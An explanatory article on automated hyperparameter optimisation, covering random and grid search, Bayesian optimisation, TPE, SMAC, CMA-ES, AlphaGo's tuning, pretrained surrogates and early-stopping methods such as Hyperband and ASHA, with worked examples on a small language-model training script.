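# Automated hyperparameter optimisation and how far AI systems can tune their own training

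## Hyperparameters and why choosing them is hard

Hyperparameter optimisation uses an automatic procedure, instead of manual trial and error, to choose the settings of a machine-learning training run. A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not learn, such as the size of the steps that training takes or the number of layers in a neural network. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a survey by Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), defines hyperparameters as variables that configure the behaviour of a learning algorithm, and calls one full assignment of values a configuration. The word "hyperparameter" already had a precise and different meaning in Bayesian statistics. In its public guide to tuning neural networks, Google says it prefers "metaparameter" but follows common usage.

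Hyperparameter settings can decide which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell positive from negative product reviews. The tuned classifier reached 91.56% accuracy. Convolutional neural networks were the state of the art at the time, and two of them scored 91.58% and 92.22%. Automatic tuning also raised the win rate of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself.

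### What training does and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that run from thousands to hundreds of billions. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs were. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus then yields the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves each weight a small distance the other way. In its simplest form the step is

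θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, ∇ℓ(θₜ) is the gradient of the loss, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

A network can reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it, so engineers keep some data out of training and measure the loss on that data. Hyperparameters are usually chosen to minimise this validation loss.

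For language models a convenient unit of it is bits per byte. Mintlify's *loss evaluation*, a documentation page for the small language-model code base nanochat, gives the formula:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × total bytes of text)

The total loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct token in the validation text. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it from natural-logarithm units (nats) to bits, and dividing again by the number of bytes in the text gives bits per byte. A model that scores 1.0 needs an average of one bit to encode a byte of text, which takes eight bits uncompressed, so lower scores are better. Andrej Karpathy uses bits per byte in the small training program in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which is built on nanochat, because two models may split the same text into different tokens, and a loss per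 token would not compare them fairly.

Somebody must still choose the learning rate. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss fluctuates or rises sharply without recovering. If it is too low, the run is stable but uses up its computing time with little progress. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training language models, shows both failures on a model with a billion weights. Of the four learning rates tested, 0.05 diverged almost immediately and 0.0001 learned much more slowly than the rest. The other two, 0.0005 and 0.005, did about equally well.

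Most runs also vary the learning rate on a schedule. It rises from near zero during a warmup, which avoids early instability, and usually falls again towards the end. Batch size is the amount of data used for each step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but allows fewer steps from the same amount of data. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which keeps the weights from growing large. Depth is the number of layers, and width is how many numbers represent each token between layers.

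The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the hyperparameters it used for a family of open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model, with about 375 billion weights, has 61 layers and a width of 6,144. The team trained it with a peak learning rate of 0.00014, a warmup of 4,500 steps, batches of 33.5 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.073. The smallest, with 0.9 billion weights, had a peak learning rate nearly six times as high.

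### Fourteen settings of a small model

Karpathy's program, a handier example, trains a language model of about 50 million weights for exactly five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) took fourteen settings from its training script and gave each a range. A set of hyperparameters and their ranges is called a search space, and each training run that tests a configuration is called a trial. Karpathy's defaults score about 0.991 bits per byte.

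| Setting | What it controls | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of layers | 4–24 | 8 |
| Aspect ratio | Width divided by depth | 32–128 | 64 |
| Head dimension | Size of each attention head, the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens | 64–256 | 128 |
| Window pattern | Which layers look back over the full context (L) and which over a shorter stretch (S) | six patterns | SSSL |
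| Device batch size | Text sequences on the GPU at one time | 32–256 | 128 |
| Total batch size | Tokens behind each step | 65,536–2,097,152 | 524,288 |
| Embedding learning rate | Step size for the table that turns tokens into numbers | 0.01–2.0 | 0.6 |
| Unembedding learning rate | Step size for the output layer | 0.0005–0.05 | 0.004 |
| Matrix learning rate | Step size for the large weight matrices inside the layers | 0.005–0.2 | 0.04 |
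| Scalar learning rate | Step size for single numbers that scale each layer's signals | 0.05–2.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight decay | Strength of the shrinking | 0–0.5 | 0.2 |
| Warmup ratio | Share of the run spent raising the learning rates | 0–0.3 | 0 |
| Warmdown ratio | Share of the run spent lowering them | 0.1–0.8 | 0.5 |
| Final learning-rate fraction | Learning rate at the end, as a share of the peak | 0–0.2 | 0 |

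Choosing among these values is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Training is the inner problem: with the configuration fixed, it looks for weights that give a low loss on the training data. The outer problem is to find the configuration whose trained weights give the lowest validation loss. In the notation of Franceschi and colleagues:

minimise f(λ) = M(h_λ, V) over all λ in Λ, where h_λ = A(D, λ)

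Here λ is a configuration and Λ is the search space. A is the learning algorithm, which turns the training data D and the configuration into a trained model h_λ. M measures the quality of h_λ on the validation data V, for example by its loss.

Hyperparameters that restrain the model cannot be chosen by minimising the training loss jointly with the weights. A penalty on large weights can only increase that loss, so joint minimisation would reduce the penalty to the smallest allowed value, whatever the data. Other settings, such as the number of layers or the window pattern, take discrete values and so have no gradient to follow. Repeated use in the outer search also makes the validation data a less reliable measure of quality. The best of several hundred trials scores well partly by luck, so an unbiased estimate of its quality requires a third, untouched test set.

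### Costly, noisy and entangled trials

Measuring f(λ) for a single configuration requires training a model. Trying only three values for each of the fourteen settings would mean training 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969, configurations. At five minutes each, one GPU could train 288 a day and would need about 45 years to finish. Ferreira and colleagues used a finer grid, dividing the range of each of the thirteen numerical settings into five bins, which gives about 1.2 billion cells. The search methods they measured visited between 29 and 805 of them.

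Spending more on GPUs can shorten the 45 years for a model this small. Hugging Face secured 384 GPUs for roughly a month to train SmolLM3, which has three billion weights. That much GPU time is enough for about 3.3 million five-minute trials of the small model, more than two thirds of the grid, but only one training run of SmolLM3. Tuning on shorter runs is an imperfect solution, because the best learning rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

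Randomness also makes configurations hard to compare, because random starting weights and data order give two runs of the same configuration slightly different losses. A small gap between two configurations may therefore be due to chance. The K2 Team tested batch size on small models of three widths, with nine learning rates for each width and batch size. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss at every width, by 2.7% to 5.1%. The validation loss fell by 1.1% at one width and 0.4% at another, but rose by 0.1% at the third, which could be a real effect or chance. The team then halved the batch size it had planned for its largest model, which seems a reasonable bet.

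If the settings acted independently, the size of the grid would hardly matter. One could tune them one at a time, and three values for each of fourteen settings would take 42 trials, or three and a half hours. They do not act independently, and depth is the plainest case. Width in this model is depth times aspect ratio, so going from 8 layers to 24 triples the width as well. The weights in a layer grow with the square of its width, and the layers together then hold 27 times as many. Whether 24 layers fit in memory thus depends on the aspect ratio, and on the device batch size too. When Ferreira and colleagues drew configurations at random, 56% of them crashed for lack of memory, although every single value lay within its permitted range. (A crash takes under thirty seconds, which is how random search got through some 568 trials in its day.)

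Learning rate and weight decay are partners in the same piece of arithmetic. Under AdamW, the most common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), each step multiplies the weights by one minus the product of the two settings. The K2 Team therefore worked with a combined quantity:

timescale = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

The weight-decay timescale measures how long weight decay takes to fade earlier values of the weights, as a share of the whole run. For the 375-billion-weight model it is about 0.22. Doubling either the learning rate or the length of the run halves this timescale if weight decay stays the same. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, in experiments that train several times over on the same data, a higher weight decay raises the best learning rate.

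Batch size is harder to choose. According to Google, it interacts most strongly with the optimiser and regularisation settings, and the difference in validation results between two batch sizes typically disappears once each is tuned separately. A reliable rule for converting settings from one batch size to another would avoid this retuning. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to multiply the learning rate by √k when the batch size grows k-fold, but it warns that the details depend on the optimiser.

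Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested such rules with Muon, a newer optimiser that Karpathy's program also uses. They tried 216 rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, and no single rule was best for both. The best rule for the language model kept the learning rates fixed and raised weight decay in proportion to batch size, while the √k rule was best for the image classifier. The best optimiser also depended on batch size. When the optimisers were retuned at each batch size, one called SOAP ranked first up to one million tokens per batch and third at two million.

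The search is easier than these difficulties suggest. Hugging Face says that, for a given model size and computing budget, performance stays close to its best over a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes. For SmolLM3, batches of two million and four million tokens gave almost the same loss. A tuner therefore has to find a good region and can ignore most of the 4.8 million cells, which is probably why a few hundred trials can make progress.

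### Four degrees of automation

In the least automated of the automatic methods, an algorithm searches a space that people defined. Ferreira and colleagues had a program collect the fourteen hyperparameter names from the training script, but they set the ranges by hand. The algorithm picks numbers, receives a score and picks more numbers, with no representation of what any number is for, such as setting the learning rate.

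A language model can choose hyperparameters in place of a conventional algorithm. Its prompt contains the goal, the hardware, the permitted ranges and the results so far, and it replies with a value for each listed setting but cannot change anything else. The model can draw on what it learned from text about training networks, though the best conventional algorithms still did better in this comparison.

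An agent that edits the training code is not limited to a fixed list of hyperparameters. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which here let it run training experiments and read the results. In Karpathy's set-up, a person writes instructions in a text file. The agent then changes the training script, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if bits per byte fell or discards it otherwise. It repeats this about twelve times an hour. It may alter the architecture, the optimiser or the training loop, so it chooses what to vary as well as by how much. It may not change the five-minute limit or the file that contains the evaluation.

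In these experiments, the tuner and the model being trained are separate. A language model with 27 billion weights, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tunes a model with 50 million weights, and doing so does not improve the tuner. In self-tuning, a model configures the training of its own weights or its successor's. It could use the same tools as Karpathy's agent, but each trial would take far more compute. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, and a run of that size cannot be repeated 288 times a day.

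## Methods that choose the next configuration to try

A search method is a rule for choosing the next configuration to try. Grid search and random search do not use the results of earlier trials. Adaptive methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, use those results to choose better configurations. This can save many trials, but a few unlucky early results can also lead the search to the wrong region of the search space.

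### Grid and random search

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter, trains a model with every combination, and returns the configuration with the best score. It is easy to program and to spread over many machines, and it works well with one or two hyperparameters. But the number of trials is the product of the lengths of the lists, so three values for each of fourteen hyperparameters make 4.8 million configurations.

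Random search draws each hyperparameter's value at random from its range, trains the configuration, and repeats until the budget runs out. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued that it beats grid search because the loss usually depends on only a few of the hyperparameters. Suppose there are two, and only the learning rate matters. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine trials, while random search tests nine. Each additional hyperparameter that does not matter multiplies the size of the grid but does not increase the number of random trials needed.

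They tested this on small neural networks with seven hyperparameters and eight image datasets, for which other researchers had already run grids of about 100 trials each. Eight random trials matched or beat the grids. Between one and four of the seven settings had much effect, depending on the dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the strength of the weight penalty was important for some datasets and the size of the network for others, so an engineer could not have known in advance which settings needed a finer grid.

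Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found much the same in newer networks. They trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three scenarios, one of them a language model with 33 million weights. Near the best configuration, the loss has the shape of a smooth bowl plus random noise of constant size. If one leaves out the noise, the chance that a random trial scores below some loss y is

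P(loss ≤ y) ∝ (y − y\*)^(γ/2)

where y\* is the lowest loss possible and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. They estimated γ at 2 for three image classifiers with seven hyperparameters, and at 1 for two language-understanding models with five. It follows from the formula that after k trials the typical gap to the best loss is proportional to k^(−2/γ). With γ at 2, doubling the number of trials halves the gap. If all fourteen settings of Karpathy's program mattered equally, doubling would close only about 9% of it.

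A simpler calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. Call the best 5% of the search space the target. One random trial misses it with probability 0.95, so 60 independent trials hit it at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of random trials needed to find a configuration in the best 5% does not depend on the number of hyperparameters. But the best 5% of a badly chosen space may not be very good. Because 56% of random configurations of Karpathy's program crash, the best 5% of its search space is the best 11% of the configurations that run. Sixty trials have only a 45% chance of finding a configuration in the best 1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 trials.

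Lourie and colleagues recommend drawing positive quantities such as learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling gets an equal share of the trials. For the matrix learning rate in Karpathy's program (0.005 to 0.2), uniform draws would put only 18% of trials below the default of 0.04, while logarithmic draws would put 56% there.

Random points also leave gaps and clumps. Quasi-random sequences space the points more evenly. In simulations by Bergstra and Bengio, the Sobol sequence, one of these, found a hidden target slightly more often than random points did. *Quasi-random search*, a page of Google's tuning guide, gives another reason to use them: an adaptive algorithm may neglect the middle of a range after some unlucky early trials, even if equally good points lie there.

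The weakness of all these methods is that they don't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Bergstra and Bengio also tried random search on deep belief networks, an older architecture that had 32 hyperparameters in their set-up. Random search did worse on two of seven datasets than an expert who had combined manual tuning with grid search.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation records every configuration tried so far and its loss. After a few initial trials, it fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the loss of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the predicted loss and its uncertainty into a score, and the configuration with the highest score is tried next. The optimiser then adds the result to its record, refits the surrogate and repeats the process. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization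 of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012), Snoek, Larochelle and Adams argue that the extra computation is justified when each trial means training a network, because training takes much longer than the few seconds spent choosing the configuration.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the losses of any set of configurations as jointly normal random variables, and assumes that similar configurations have similar losses. A kernel expresses the similarity, for example

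k(a, b) = v · exp(−Σᵢ ((aᵢ − bᵢ) / lᵢ)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of hyperparameter i in two configurations, v is the variance of the loss before any trial, and lᵢ is a length scale. A long length scale means that the setting can change a lot with little effect on the loss. The software estimates the length scales from the trials themselves. (Bergstra and Bengio used the same device to find out which of their seven settings mattered.)

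Take a single hyperparameter and suppose that, before any trial, the prediction is a loss of 1.000 everywhere with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.010. One trial then scores 0.980. Half a length scale away from it, the prediction falls to 0.984 and the uncertainty to 0.006. Two length scales away, both are almost unchanged. With many trials the same reasoning takes the form

μ(λ) = m + k(λ)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ (y − m)

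s²(λ) = k(λ, λ) − k(λ)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ k(λ)

where μ(λ) is the predicted loss of configuration λ and s(λ) its uncertainty. The list y holds the measured losses, m is the loss predicted before any trial, K holds the kernel values for all pairs of tried configurations, k(λ) holds those between λ and each tried configuration, I is the identity matrix, and ν is the variance of the noise.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best loss so far, f\*, counting a failure to beat it as zero. For minimisation it is

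EI(λ) = E[max(f\* − f(λ), 0)] = (f\* − μ) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (f\* − μ) / s

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term is larger when the predicted loss is low, and the second is larger when the prediction is more uncertain.

Suppose the best loss so far is 0.980 bits per byte and there are two candidates:

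| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Uncertainty | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| z | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Probability of beating 0.980 | 98% | 42% |
| Expected improvement | 0.0020 | 0.0031 |

Configuration A is almost certain to give a small gain. Configuration B is more likely than not to be worse than the current best, but it could be far better, and its expected improvement is higher than A's, so the method tries B. If B's uncertainty were only 0.005, its expected improvement would fall to about 0.0012 and the method would try A instead.

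According to Franceschi and colleagues, Snoek and his co-authors used this approach to beat an expert's settings for a small image classifier by 3% in test error, which started the wide interest in Bayesian optimisation for tuning. Its main weakness is that it depends heavily on the kernel. If the loss jumps suddenly, or if the first few trials suggest the wrong length scales, the surrogate's predictions for a region can be wrong but have low estimated uncertainty, so the search never tries that region. The matrix inversion also takes eight times as long when the number of trials doubles, which hardly matters for a few hundred five-minute trials but does for tens of thousands.

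### How DeepMind tuned AlphaGo

*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-documented early use of Bayesian optimisation. AlphaGo picked its moves by tree search, which plays out possible continuations and estimates who is winning in the resulting positions. The team already had fairly reliable ways to train the networks, so it tuned how widely the search explored, how it combined two estimates of a position, and how much time it spent on each move. These were settings of the program that used the trained networks, not settings for training them.

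The team had first tried a grid search, tuning one setting at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games against a fixed version of AlphaGo, or 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. For Bayesian optimisation they cut this to 50 games per configuration, which raised the standard error of a win rate near 50% from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points. They could tolerate this much noise because they could estimate it from the number of games and give the estimate to the Gaussian process with each result. At the end they chose the configuration with the highest predicted win rate, because the highest measured rate would often have been due to luck.

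In two rounds of development before AlphaGo's match with the champion Lee Sedol, versions with a tuned tree search won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against the untuned version, gains of 94 and 103 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The detailed results attribute the better-known win rate of 66.5% to a tuned formula for allotting time to moves, tested against a fixed 30 seconds per move. The largest gains, between 129 and 300 Elo points, came from tuning fast versions that spent about a quarter of a second on each move and generated training data for the networks. At that speed the best settings were very different from the usual ones, and the team's experience was of little use.

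Many of the settings interacted, so adjusting them one at a time, or in some cases even in pairs, could not have reached the values the optimiser found. One interaction made tuning difficult for the optimiser too. A formula set the balance between the two estimates of a position using a starting value and a slope, and the best starting value depended heavily on the slope. When the team plotted the results, they saw that all the good combinations gave nearly the same balance at move 150. They rewrote the formula around move 150, which made the two settings independent.

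Chen and colleagues compared each tuned version with its untuned predecessor, not with random search on the same budget. The gains are therefore evidence for automatic tuning, but perhaps weaker evidence for Bayesian optimisation in particular. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation to choose the hyperparameters for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, and then reused them for AlphaZero.

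### TPE and SMAC

A Gaussian process with the kernel above suits numbers that vary smoothly. It does not naturally handle a choice among six window patterns, or a setting that exists only under certain conditions. For example, the dropout rate (the share of signals that training switches off at random) of a third layer exists only if the network has a third layer. Bergstra and colleagues designed the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) for search spaces with such settings in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011). TPE models where the good configurations lie and where the bad ones lie, rather than predicting the loss of a configuration.

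Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the procedure. After some random trials, TPE sorts all results by loss and puts the best into a good group, 15% of them in the original version, and the rest into a bad group. After 100 trials that makes 15 good and 85 bad. Within each group it centres a small bell curve on every trial, adds one broad curve that covers the whole range, and averages them, which gives two densities. TPE then draws a batch of candidates from the good density and runs the one with the highest ratio

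p_good(λ) / p_bad(λ)

For instance, if 8 of the 15 good trials but only 10 of the 85 bad ones had a matrix learning rate between 0.03 and 0.05, the ratio there would be about 4.5, and TPE would favour that range.

The ratio ranks candidates by their probability of landing in the good group, not by how far they might beat it. This favours safe candidates like A over gambles like B, so TPE tends to search close to what has already worked. The broad curve counteracts this. When Watanabe removed it in a demonstration on an artificial function with several valleys, the search stayed in the first valley it found.

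The original TPE also models each hyperparameter separately and multiplies the densities. Suppose the good trials combine either a high learning rate with low weight decay or the reverse. TPE will then rate high values of both as equally promising, although no good trial had them. A later version avoids this mistake by placing one joint curve on each trial. Watanabe tested 1,024 combinations of TPE's own control settings on 51 problems and recommends the joint version, among other choices.

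TPE is now a routine tool, included in popular tuning libraries such as Optuna and Hyperopt. *Deep-learning surrogate model for rapid quantum-noise computation in dual-pump fiber-optic phase-sensitive amplifiers* (2026) used Optuna's TPE to propose 100 configurations for a network that predicts noise in optical equipment, while a second algorithm stopped weak trials early.

SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) keeps the loop of Bayesian optimisation but replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees each fitted to a different random sample of the trials. Each tree splits the trials by simple tests, such as whether depth exceeds 12 or whether the window pattern is SSSL. For a new configuration, it predicts the average loss of the trials on the same branch. The mean of the trees' predictions is the predicted loss, and the spread of their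 predictions is the uncertainty. *Auto-WEKA* (2012) contrasts SMAC, which models the loss given the configuration, with TPE, which models the configuration given the loss.

Trees easily handle categorical hyperparameters and sudden jumps in performance. However, their predictions are flat between splits, and in a region without any trials the trees may all give similar predictions with no data to support them. The estimated uncertainty there is then too low, so expected improvement underestimates the value of exploring that region.

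### CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) does not predict the loss at all. It maintains a normal distribution over configurations, a cloud of likely candidates, and gradually moves and reshapes it:

λᵢ = m + σ yᵢ, with yᵢ drawn from N(0, C)

The mean m is now the configuration at the centre of the cloud, rather than a predicted loss. The step size σ sets the cloud's overall width, and the covariance matrix C sets its shape. The diagonal entries of C determine how much each hyperparameter varies, and the off-diagonal entries determine which hyperparameters vary together.

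CMA-ES works in generations. With fourteen hyperparameters, the usual rule draws eleven configurations at a time. After training all eleven, CMA-ES ranks them by loss and keeps roughly the better half. The new mean is a weighted average of these, in which the best configuration counts most. The covariance matrix then changes according to

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the configurations kept, with weights wᵢ. The vector p tracks the mean's recent movements, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that set how quickly old information fades. The update stretches the cloud in directions that have led to lower losses. If good configurations combine a higher learning rate with lower weight decay, the entry for that pair becomes negative, and later draws tend to raise one while lowering the other.

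A similar record of movements controls the step size σ. If the mean has moved in the same direction for several generations, the cloud is probably too small, so σ grows. If the movements cancel out, the mean is circling a minimum, so σ shrinks.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the losses, so one extreme value cannot distort it. But it needs many trials to learn the shape of the cloud. A covariance matrix for fourteen hyperparameters has 105 separate entries, while 100 trials amount to nine generations and a day of five-minute trials to about 26. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, left CMA-ES out of a large collection of tuning runs because it typically needs more than the 100 trials they allowed. CMA-ES also has difficulty with categories, because the window pattern has to become a number that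 the program rounds to the nearest of six options.

### Crashes, many settings and parallel trials

Google warns that sophisticated search algorithms do not always handle failed trials correctly. In random search, a crash only wastes a trial. A Gaussian process, however, is fitted to numerical results, and a crashed trial may not produce one. If the program discards crashes, the uncertainty around those configurations stays high and expected improvement keeps selecting trials there. If it records a huge loss such as 100, the smooth surface fitted by the Gaussian process bends towards that value, and the predictions for good configurations nearby become useless.

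One common compromise is to give a crashed trial the worst loss of any finished trial. Another is to fit a separate model of the probability that a configuration will run, and to multiply expected improvement by that probability. If candidate B above had an even chance of crashing and A had none, B's score would drop from 0.0031 to 0.0015 and the optimiser would try A next. Crashes are easier to handle in TPE, which can put them in the bad group, and in CMA-ES, which can rank them last.

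Adding hyperparameters hurts a Gaussian process more than it hurts random search. A space with fourteen settings has 16,384 corners, so after 300 trials nearly every untried configuration is far from all the tried ones. Unless the fitted length scales show that most settings hardly matter, the predictions are all about equally uncertain, and expected improvement is little help in choosing between configurations. The AlphaGo team tuned only three to ten settings at a time. They estimated how much each setting contributed to playing strength and kept the most influential ones for later versions.

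Parallel trials are a problem for any method that learns from results. If eight GPUs become free together, the configuration with the highest expected improvement is the same for all eight. A standard remedy is to pretend that each running trial has already returned its predicted loss, which lowers the uncertainty around that configuration and moves the next proposal elsewhere. When DeepMind tuned AlphaGo, it added the latest results to the model and launched another configuration whenever machines became free, rather than waiting for a whole batch to finish. Even so, proposals made with less information are generally worse. Google points out that quasi-random search is statistically the same whether the trials run together or one after another. CMA-ES can train a whole generation at once without making its proposals worse, but it needs much larger generations to make good use of hundreds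 of GPUs.

### Surrogates trained in advance

All these methods normally start each search with only the hyperparameter ranges, even if the same engineers tuned a similar model the week before. Older ways of using results from earlier searches start from configurations that did well on similar datasets, or fit the Gaussian process to the earlier results before the new search begins. More recent work trains a neural network in advance to do part of the optimiser's job.

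One approach uses a prior-data fitted network, which is a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) trained on artificial datasets. For each dataset, the network receives some pairs of inputs and outputs and learns to predict the outputs for the remaining inputs. *α-PFN* (2026) explains that the network learns to approximate the correct Bayesian prediction for the distribution the artificial datasets came from. In a search, the network receives the configurations tried so far and their losses, and a single pass gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty for every candidate, without refitting.

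*GIT-BO* (2025) uses TabPFN v2, a general network of this kind for tables of data, as its surrogate. It uses the slope of the network's predictions to find the few directions in the search space that matter, and concentrates the search there. On 60 problem variants with up to 500 dimensions, *GIT-BO* reports a better balance of result and computing time than leading Gaussian-process methods. TabPFN also accepts categories and missing values without manual preparation, according to *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026). However, TabPFN was not trained on real tuning runs, so it adds speed and flexibility but no knowledge from past runs.

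Klein and colleagues trained models with up to 80 million weights to continue records of tuning runs by writing the next configuration. To produce the records, they ran six search methods, including TPE and random search, 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks, which gave 557,100 runs of 100 trials. To make this many trials feasible, they took the losses from existing tables of results, or estimated them from the nearest recorded configurations, instead of training new networks. The largest model came close to the original methods on new tasks, including some with unfamiliar search spaces, but less close on unfamiliar artificial functions. It takes about half a second to propose each configuration.

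These models imitate existing optimisers but do not beat them. Klein and colleagues write that beating them would require another stage of training. Two collections supply 91.4% of the models' tasks, so the training data is less varied than one would expect from the number of runs. *ZeroShotOpt* (2025) tries to go beyond imitation by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to stored runs of several expert optimisers on artificial functions. It generally matches or beats the best variant of Bayesian optimisation, but does worse on some families of test problems.

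Another method uses past trials to choose configurations in advance, so it needs no surrogate. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) trained 4,000 random configurations of small models for tabular data on each of 4,000 artificial datasets. They then picked a short list, typically of 25, that most often beat a random list of the same length. For a new dataset, an engineer trains all the configurations on the list, which can run in parallel, and keeps the best model or combines them.

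With equal numbers of training runs, lists chosen on the artificial datasets did better than lists chosen on 182 real ones, but in the main comparison only once the total reached about half a million to a million runs. Per dataset, the real ones were more useful. The lists also did worse than random ones for some models on some collections of datasets, most often where the test data came from a later period or from different groups than the training data.

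The same number of trials with Karpathy's five-minute program would require 16 million runs, which would take about 150 years on one GPU. A laboratory with 3,000 GPUs could finish them in under three weeks, but only because the model is so small.

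## Stopping weak trials early and changing settings during training

Random search and Bayesian optimisation, as described so far, train every configuration to the end, even those that are clearly failing. Stopping weak trials early leaves time to test more configurations. Another group of methods keeps the number of runs constant but changes their hyperparameters during training. Both approaches evaluate models that are only partly trained, and those evaluations can be wrong.

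### Successive halving

Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left. It need not drop exactly half each time. Suppose that a full run takes 81 units of training, and that each round keeps the best third of the trials and triples their training:

| Round | Configurations | Training of each, in units | Cost if every trial restarts | Cost if survivors resume |
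|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 configurations in full would take 6,561 units. That is 16 times the cost with restarts, and 22 times the cost if survivors resume from saved weights. In Karpathy's five-minute program a unit would be 3.7 seconds, so the 81 full trials would take 6.75 hours on one GPU and successive halving about 18 minutes. (This ignores the time the program needs to start, which would matter a great deal in a trial of 3.7 seconds.)

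### How many configurations to start with

Successive halving requires someone to choose the number of configurations in advance. A budget of 405 units is enough to train 81 configurations for an average of five units each, or five configurations in full. The better choice depends on how soon good configurations start to outperform bad ones, which is usually unknown.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) analyses this using the furthest a run's current loss can be from its final loss. Suppose two configurations will end at 0.980 and 0.990 bits per byte. Their order is certain only when both runs are within 0.005 of their final losses. If they get that close after three units of training, starting with 81 configurations is sensible. If they need 60 units, even the last elimination, at 27 units, could remove the better configuration.

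Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. In an example from Li and colleagues, the first run starts with 81 configurations at one unit each, and later runs start with 27 at three units, nine at nine, six at 27 and five at 81. The last run is ordinary random search. If trials restart from scratch in each round, this tests 128 configurations for 1,701 units, equivalent to 21 full trials. When they tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits, starting with 27 configurations worked best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without needing that number in advance.

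They also compared search methods on three larger image datasets, giving each method enough training for 50 full trials. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. It was also over ten times as fast as standard Bayesian methods on two of the datasets. On the third, which contains photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian methods were competitive, and a version of SMAC with early stopping beat Hyperband. Repeating only Hyperband's most aggressive schedule worked better than the full method on the other two datasets, so bad configurations there must have been easy to recognise early.

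### Asynchronous halving and BOHB

When successive halving runs on many machines, some sit idle at the end of each round because, as Franceschi and colleagues point out, no trial can move up until the slowest one has finished. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) presents asynchronous successive halving (ASHA), which removes this wait. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA searches from the highest level down for a trial that is in the best third of those finished at its level and has not yet moved up. It gives the first one it finds more training. If there is none, it starts a new random configuration at the lowest level.

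The best of the first three trials to finish therefore moves up at once, even if dozens of later ones turn out better. Li and colleagues estimate that the number of mistaken promotions at the first level is roughly the square root of the number of trials. For 900 trials, that would be about 30 mistakes among 300 promotions, which seems a small drawback given that every machine stays busy.

In one test, the time to train a configuration averaged 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 27, so waiting for the slowest caused especially long delays. ASHA found a good configuration in under 25 minutes on 25 machines, compared with about 700 minutes on one machine. When tuning a language model on 500 machines, it was about three times as fast as the default algorithm of Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. Vizier ran without its own early stopping, which had a bug at the time. Some configurations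 also had enormous losses, which disrupted Vizier's predictions even after the team capped them but didn't disrupt ASHA's rankings.

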